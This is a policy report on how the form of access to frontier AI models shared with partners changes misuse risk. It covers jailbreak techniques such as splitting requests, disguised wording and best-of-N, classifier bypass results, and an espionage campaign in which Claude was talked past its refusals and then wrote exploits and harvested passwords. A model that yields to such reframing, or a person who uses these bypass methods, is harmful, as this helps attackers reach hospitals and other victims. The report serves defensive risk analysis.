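# How the form of access changes the misuse risk of sharing frontier AI models with partners

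## The four ways to share a model, and what counts as added risk

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sell the use of those models to the public. They also share them with outside organisations they have chosen and vetted, which this report calls partners. Partners sometimes get a model before the public does, and sometimes get it with looser restrictions. Some partners are security teams. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described scaling its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. Other partners include outside evaluators and government institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities, and companies that build the models into their own products.

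A partner may get only a login to the developer's servers, or it may get a disk containing the whole model. This technical arrangement, called the form of access, determines who holds the model and who runs its protections. It affects the risk of misuse even when everyone trusts the partner, because honest organisations can also lose passwords and disks.

### What a model is and what guards it

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. During inference, a computer applies the finished model's weights to an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Fine-tuning is extra training on new data, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. These definitions follow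 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who can read the file can copy it and, with enough hardware, run the copy.

Developers can guard against misuse in two ways. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, which builds the refusals into its weights, and they can run checks around the model on a service they host. Suppose a user of a hosted service asks for working code to exploit an unpatched flaw in a hospital's remote-login software. The request arrives with an account key, so the developer knows which customer sent it. A classifier, a smaller program that scores text for signs of misuse, can block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its training. If the model complies, another classifier can block the code before it reaches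 the user. The service also logs the exchange, so an analyst may notice a week later that the same account has asked about eleven other hospitals, and close the account.

In this story the refusal is the only model-level safeguard, a protection that training has put into the weights. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts both among the methods that alter the weights or the training. The account key, the classifiers, the log and the ban are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model.

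The user could try again and present the request as an authorised test of the hospital's own network. Models that decline a harmful request will often comply once someone reframes it or adds text to it, according to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency. The refusal may well fail, leaving the classifiers and the log as the remaining safeguards, and these can fail too. Monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, so a log reduces risk only if somebody acts on it in time.

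The last way is to let the user run a copy of the weights on a private machine. That copy runs without the account key, the classifiers or the log, unless the user installs some. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the refusal training, and the user can remove it by fine-tuning, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

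A partner such as a security firm may send the hospital request for good reasons. Kapoor and colleagues note that looking for vulnerabilities with a hosted model is not necessarily misuse, and legitimate searches are hard for a classifier to distinguish from malicious ones. Some developers therefore offer vetted users a version that refuses less. That decision is separate from the form of access, but the risks compound if the partner runs a permissive model on its own hardware, because there may be no log of its use as there would be on the developer's servers.

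### Structured access

The idea of letting others use a model without giving them the model itself is recent. In 2019 OpenAI published the smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones, because it believed the smaller ones were less open to misuse. In 2020 it kept the weights of the successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved users send requests through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for communication between programs. Shevlane (2022) named this general approach and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*, using GPT-3 as an early example.

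The theory treats a model as both information and a tool. As a file, it is information that people can inspect and copy; on the right computer, it is a tool they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane argues that the alternative, publishing some of the information and withholding the rest, works badly for technologies with both good and bad uses, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs worried the Microsoft researchers who built it. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online had the full model, and the others could not produce any text. A developer also cannot take information back after sharing it, and the recipient can pass it on.

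Structured access needs both use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which prevent the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Both are easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane calls applying them on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle". He also raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. A companion piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, ties the approach to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only once they are irreversible. A developer that has not released the weights can still withdraw the model after learning its effects.

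A later paper, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), refines the vocabulary by separating which part of the model a developer shares, what users may do with it and who gets it. The paper also criticizes research for concentrating on access for the general public and neglecting governments, auditors and other outside parties. The criticism is fair. Because of this gap, much of the evidence relevant to partners comes from the debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and it applies only partly to partners.

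Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that a model can be available without being accessible. A model is available if its developer has decided to share it, and accessible if the recipient has the resources, technical means and documentation to use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is available to anyone. But its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each. The total of about $200,000, before servers, is too much for most individuals but hardly for a state or a well-funded criminal group, and renting processors lowers the barrier further. Conversely, a simple chat window can make a model accessible to malicious people with few computer skills, even if nobody outside the developer can download its weights. The form of access therefore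 determines what a misuser could obtain, but how much harm follows depends on their resources and skill.

### The four forms

Three questions are enough to tell the forms of access apart.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights? | Who runs the system-level safeguards? | Who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API access | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Fine-tuning access | The developer | The developer | The partner, by supplying training data, within limits that the developer sets |
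| On-premises deployment | The partner or its contractor has them on its machines, without freedom to copy them | The partner or its contractor, with whatever tools the developer supplies | The developer, for as long as the protections on the weights hold |
| Weight transfer | The partner, in readable form | The partner, if it chooses to | The partner |

With monitored API access, the partner sends requests to a model that the developer hosts and can monitor. Fine-tuning access also leaves the weights with the developer, but the partner's data can change them and so alter the model-level safeguards. On-premises deployment moves the model into a facility or an isolated cloud controlled by the partner or its contractor. Weight transfer gives the partner a file that it can read, copy and modify.

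The difference between on-premises deployment and weight transfer depends on how well encryption, special hardware or a contract keeps the partner's own administrators away from the weights. If a determined administrator could read the weights from the machine's memory, the partner has in effect received them, even if the arrangement is formally an on-premises deployment.

Publishing the weights for everyone differs from all of these, though weight transfer also gives the recipient a copy of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle option for models that pass a safety threshold and still have clear scientific value. Only credentialed researchers could download them, under an arrangement modeled on medical data collections such as the UK Biobank. In this report's terms, that is weight transfer to a vetted group.

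### Four routes to misuse

The most obvious risk of sharing a model is that the partner itself misuses it. NIST's guidelines call this unauthorised use, meaning the abuse of technical access that the user holds legitimately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats such misuse by evaluators as an extreme case, which seems right for organisations with a reputation to lose.

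A rogue employee at a trustworthy partner is more likely than a rogue partner. NIST warns developers about insiders who act maliciously or work with an outside attacker, and suggests countermeasures such as logging what staff do with a model and requiring several people to act together to open it. A partner's employees pose the same problem, but the developer did not hire them and may not be able to see what they do.

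An intruder can use the model in the partner's name without anyone's cooperation, by stealing the partner's API key or taking over a computer on which an employee has logged in. A thief can also take the model itself by copying its weights. A slower kind of theft is distillation, in which the thief trains another model on the original's outputs until it acquires some of the same abilities. NIST classes both intrusion and theft as unauthorised access, but their consequences are very different. An intruder with a stolen key is still subject to the developer's safeguards and loses access when the developer cancels the key, whereas a thief with the weights has a copy that the developer can't monitor or switch off.

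Vetting and contracts mainly influence how the partner itself behaves. They do less to restrain a single employee, and contracts don't bind intruders or thieves. The form of access affects every route to misuse because it determines what can be abused or stolen at the partner's end. A rogue employee can send harmful requests through a monitored API, but can take the model itself if the partner has been given the weights.

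### Added risk, and added to what

Not all the harm that a shared model could do is harm that the sharing causes. NIST defines misuse risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its size. The marginal misuse risk of an access decision is the difference that the decision makes:

marginal misuse risk = expected harm with the access − expected harm at the baseline

The baseline is what people could already do with the models and tools available to them. Kapoor and colleagues insist that any claim of added risk has to state this baseline. For example, language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the added risk comes only from what they provide beyond the accurate information already on the internet, and it may be small or large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that added risk should be given as an absolute figure, because a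 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. For example, a security firm might be about to receive a model that is good at finding software flaws. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what means, such as a criminal group that breaks into the firm and uses the model to hunt for flaws in banking software. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without the model, since criminals already have automated tools for this. The third is to assess existing defences, such as the banks' own testing. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds risk. Fifth, the analyst judges how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the same model, and sixth, writes down the uncertainties and assumptions.

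When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Applying the steps themselves, they found that open-weight models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and relied on the absence of known cases. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups with ties to states were using AI tools in cyber operations, so that conclusion needs to be reassessed with the same method. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

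For an unreleased model, the baseline is a world in which nobody outside the developer has it. Misusers in that world can still use the best public hosted models, which have safeguards, and the best open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a partner receives a model's weights three months before the public release and a thief copies them immediately. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, open-weight models will take seven to ten months from the theft to match the stolen model on cyber tasks. The marginal risk of the stolen copy falls as they catch up, but this does not undo any harm done in the meantime.

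How much a public API release raises the baseline depends on the safeguards around the public version. If they hold, misusers gain little from the release, and a partner's copy of the weights adds nearly as much risk as it would have without it. If anyone can get around the public model's refusals and classifiers, the partner's copy adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn more generally against assuming that closed models are inherently safe.

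Developers disagree about what belongs in the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. The researchers fear a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed and add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem. If developers measure each new model against the riskiest models already released, each one can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For open weights, which can't be withdrawn once released, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with a developer's own previous release as a slippery slope.

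The baseline can shift in the same way in partner programmes. A developer that has shared a model with twenty partners could count their access as part of the baseline for the twenty-first, who would then seem to add almost no risk. But an intruder would now have twenty-one organisations to target, and would need to breach only the one with the weakest security. A sounder baseline excludes the developer's own earlier sharing of the same model, so that the programme is assessed on the combined risk from all its partners. That risk is hard to quantify. As late as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with what was already available.

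## Monitored API access: what the developer sees and can stop

In practice, how much a developer sees and stops under monitored API access depends on the contract. Vetted partners often face fewer blocks than the public, and under some contracts the developer keeps no record of their requests.

### The path of one request

Suppose the request for code to break into a hospital's remote-login software comes from a rogue employee at a security firm the developer has vetted. The service first checks the credential attached to the request, usually an API key, which is a long secret string that a program sends instead of a password. This check is almost instant and keeps out strangers and closed accounts, but not the employee, whose key is genuine, or an intruder using somebody else's credentials, as in the April 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model.

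Developers tightened API access during 2026. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, API customers in the entry tier may use only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15 they may not use keys at all. Anthropic recommends that their programs instead authenticate through the cloud system they run on. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI accepts API requests only from an approved list of internet addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from other addresses.

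The input classifier, which comes next, catches plainly worded requests, but attackers get past it by breaking a request up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a harmful question is scattered through the functions of a computer program and the model has to piece it together. The employee doesn't need to disguise the request, because an honest tester at the firm might send the same one.

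The next safeguard is the model's own refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results that separate the effect of this layer from that of the others. OpenAI gave its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The model completed 1.5% of them under standard access and 2.0% with the system-level cyber safeguards removed, so training accounted for nearly all the refusals on these requests. However, the sample prompt that OpenAI published is blunt, and blunt requests are the easiest to refuse. The classifiers matter more when a user has already persuaded the model to comply.

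An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could evade an earlier version, which saw only the answer, by having the model disguise its wording, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

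All of this happens before the answer is complete. The remaining steps depend on the log. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class, for the same period. It then deletes them unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires otherwise. An investigator who learns in March of a trick used in January will therefore find only the exchanges that were flagged at the time.

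With a log, the developer can analyse an account's history and find misuse that is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Espionage and extortion campaigns are other examples. The rogue employee's question about one hospital looks like a routine test, but questions about twelve hospitals that aren't the firm's clients would not. The developer needs several requests to find a pattern, so the model will already have answered the first ones. An attacker can delay detection further by spreading the work over several accounts. Detection is also harder at a security firm because large volumes of hacking questions are normal there.

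Human review is slower still, because a person has to read the exchanges and may have to ask the firm whether a test was authorised. Only human review can settle that question. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can open a customer's retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Finally, the developer can suspend the account, although this can't take back answers that a misuser has already received. The terms of OpenAI's cyber programme let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. When a customer's own administrator changes a project's access to the cyber models, the change takes up to 15 minutes to take effect, which gives some idea of how quickly a suspension could work. After OpenAI found a fault in its identity checks, it removed the affected individuals from the programme and asked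 them to apply again. The US government has also used an export control directive to order the suspension of all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### How hard the classifiers are to beat

The best published measurements of classifiers come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules about what is allowed. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day on a service with a million daily conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

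The version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 needs much less computation because it uses a linear probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two scores.

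The researchers tested their systems by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The attackers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

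| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing cost, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

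The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system. Their one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and none of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. With so few successes, chance could explain the order of the three newer systems. The prize money also did not attract the most determined attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

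The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, may overstate false refusals, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. But it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemicals or viruses. A virologist would probably be refused far more often.

These results cover only weapons of mass destruction. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed cyber safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level models. Its public model Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, has additional safeguards for cyber and biology.

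*AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Fable 5 and three competitors in July. It posed questions about hacking and weapons using 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from 67 known techniques and another 500 designed by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field. The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

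The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more success against the better-defended models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system its testers examined, but the time they needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock while other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that more capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak. The protection seems to come from the developer's work on safeguards for a particular field.

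FAR.AI's tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which helps explain why two models passed. The combined evidence suggests that the best safeguards stop people who use ready-made jailbreaks and delay experts by hours or days. The delay is valuable when the developer hosts the model, because an attacker who spends 30 hours triggering classifiers from one account gives the developer 30 hours to notice. Partner access also adds less risk when public models are easy to jailbreak, because a criminal who can use one of those has little reason to break into a partner's account.

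### Why vetted partners get weaker safeguards

OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, so it removes some of them for approved users. Anthropic does much the same. Both companies therefore rely more on choosing users carefully and monitoring what they do.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which initially gave a small group of selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to scan their own and open-source software and to carry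 out penetration tests, which are authorised trial attacks. Classifiers monitored these partners' requests for misuse but did not block them, according to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's safety documentation. Any intervention would therefore come after the model had answered.

In May Anthropic loosened the programme's rules so that partners could share the flaws they had found with regulators, industry bodies and the public, Quartz (2026) reported. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This brought the number of organisations an intruder could target to about 200. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much the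 public gains from better defence at a partner. It is a poor guide to how well the partner protects its passwords, so Anthropic also required the new members to meet its security requirements before they got access.

Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has offered the same kind of access through three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak (originally Trusted Access for Cyber), has two tiers.

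| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
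| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to models trained for cyber work |

Daybreak's Red tier allows far more hacking help than its Blue tier. Blue access hardly changed how many of the advanced hacking requests GPT-5.6 Sol completed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available to Red customers that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% of them, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. An intruder in a Red account would therefore rarely need a jailbreak. OpenAI has become more cautious with stronger models. By late November 2026, it no longer reduced refusals for Blue customers on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and it required Red customers to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

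Individuals must show Anthropic a government identity document to qualify, while organisations must provide their registration details and describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence such as a professional accreditation or a client reference, and must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which can't leave much time for investigation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that vetting will not prevent all misuse.

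Some limits remain in every tier. Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion, whatever the purpose, and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, still apply. Anthropic also normally requires members to let it retain their data. Daybreak approval doesn't entitle a customer to unlogged use.

Anthropic can end access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI can do so for any safety or security reason. Users can also lose access for smaller lapses. If an organisation on Anthropic's API platform exceeds the seat limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI can withdraw approval from individuals who turn off the required account security. OpenAI's cyber terms also make customers responsible for everything that happens under their credentials.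 Customers must report suspected intrusions immediately and pay any resulting third-party claims, without the usual cap on liability. These terms give partners a strong reason to guard their accounts, but the developer learns of an intrusion through these reports only if the partner notices it.

OpenAI runs similar programmes for biology. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted institutions can use OpenAI's general models for the research described in their applications. They must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI offers this access because its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two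 tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for the life sciences. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, and Research is for frontier work and requires a further review. Research customers get the most capable model and lighter monitoring than Discovery customers, so a mistake in vetting them matters most.

### Zero data retention

Many businesses don't want a developer to keep their requests, which may contain health records, financial data or details of unpatched flaws. Under zero data retention, the developer discards the content of each exchange after processing it. Classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, and the developer can see what kind of activity they flag. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff can't read the content, and that its existing safety systems for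 such customers assess each interaction separately. The requests from the employee who asks about twelve hospitals would therefore look like twelve unrelated pieces of a security firm's normal work.

Anthropic responded by restricting zero retention. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform, with exemptions for some organisations. OpenAI has tried to keep zero retention while regaining some of the information it hides. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies in August, when OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. Under this system, content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer has. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity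 of a problem. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

The arrangement should work well against a rogue employee at an honest firm, because the firm can investigate the alert. It is weaker if the firm itself is dishonest, or if the rogue employee is the person who handles the alerts. OpenAI could still suspend the account based on the signal, but without seeing what had happened. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without retention must first set up Private Safety Processing. For customers in general, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

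Combining zero retention with reduced safeguards carries the most risk, and Anthropic allows it in some cases. An organisation exempt from retention for the Fable or Mythos models can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for its internal work. The classifiers then block less, and there is no history to analyse afterwards. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

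### Access through a cloud provider or a reseller

Many partners reach a model through a cloud company instead of the developer's own API. Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft from the start, and in August OpenAI announced that its Daybreak models were available on AWS, Amazon's cloud service (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). The model still runs on professionally managed servers, but another company stands between the developer and the user.

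When customers use Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Agent Platform, the cloud company holds the retained requests. Google's customers in the Cyber Verification Program have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and region. The programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention. This keeps most security users off Bedrock for now, but no reviewer at Anthropic would read the admitted customers' requests even if Bedrock supported human review.

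Cloud access also makes it harder to know who the user is, since the same organisation may have several cloud accounts. Anthropic therefore makes applicants link each account to an identity it has verified, which includes running a command to prove they administer the account. A suspension can then cover all linked accounts, though changes may take time to reach them.

A partner that resells access creates a bigger gap in what the developer can see. If a security firm built a chatbot on its privileged account, every request would carry the firm's credentials, and the developer might know nothing about the person typing. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and refers those who want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves each outside service individually. These can be managed services, in which the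 firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives only a finished product, such as a report that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic has also started to accept some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, on condition that it retains the data. It does not yet allow products in which outside customers write their own prompts.

### A campaign that monitoring caught

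In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage operation. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the operation with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

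The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

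Monitoring exposed the operation after the refusals had failed and some of the break-ins had happened. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it identified them, informed the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans took away the tool doing most of the group's work, but they could not recover the stolen data or prevent the group from opening new accounts or using another company's model.

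The attackers' cover story would have been even more convincing if they had used a real security firm's account. In a programme that lifts refusals for penetration testing, many of the same requests would have looked like the firm's approved work, and only the choice of targets would have revealed the attack. Zero data retention would have hidden the targets too. Anthropic's investigators could warn the victims because they could reconstruct whom the group had attacked, and for an organisation with an intruder in its network, that warning may have been more useful than the ban.

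## What escapes through an API: borrowed credentials and copied abilities

Under monitored API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the model's abilities can still reach people the developer didn't choose. An outsider can use a partner's login, or someone can save the model's answers and train another model on them. Cases of both became public in 2026.

### The Mythos Preview intrusion

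On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people outside the programme began using the model. They belonged to a private Discord group that gathers information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on April 21, relying on documents and an unnamed source. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

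The group needed a working login and the model's location on the network. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reports that one member had a login because they had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at an outside company. The group guessed the model's likely location from details of Anthropic's past practice, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup, had exposed. *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who said the group had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, the contractor's login worked for a model the contractor didn't need, and only the obscurity of the model's name protected it. The Decoder reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group also had several other unreleased Anthropic models,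 which would fit that explanation.

The members reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly, but for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. They avoided hacking partly because it might have alerted Anthropic, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. Classifiers that look for dangerous content have no reason to flag a request for a website, whoever sends it.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). VKTR noted that in the following days Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access or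 whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. The claim that the group did not attack anything therefore rests mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed source.

A second suspicion surfaced in June. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House imposed its export controls on Anthropic partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it would have got in, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the controls with the company. No published evidence connects this suspicion to the Discord group. In April, David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, had told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had, but this was a guess based on what a capable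 intelligence service would do.

Anthropic could have revoked the Discord group's access by cancelling the contractor's login, closing the vendor's environment or blocking that environment from reaching the model. The June shutdown gives an idea of how quickly access can be withdrawn. A source quoted by Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its newest model. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

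If a developer takes 14 days to learn of an intruder and another 90 minutes to cut them off, more than 99% of the intruder's time with access passes before detection. In April, a journalist's source raised the public alarm. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted by TechYes, pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, which should have made an intruder easier to spot in such a limited release.

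### Guarding the partner's login

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes two ways an outside evaluator's access can be misused. In credential compromise, an attacker obtains the evaluator's login through phishing, a break-in or an insider. In access persistence, somebody exploits a login that still works after the authorised period has ended. The report rates both risks as medium for an evaluator who can only send queries, and as high for one with access to the servers that run the model. It describes these ratings as indicative and bases them on published research, known incidents and expert judgement.

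Ordinary software has the same problem. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, an outside supplier's chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of data from those databases, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys.

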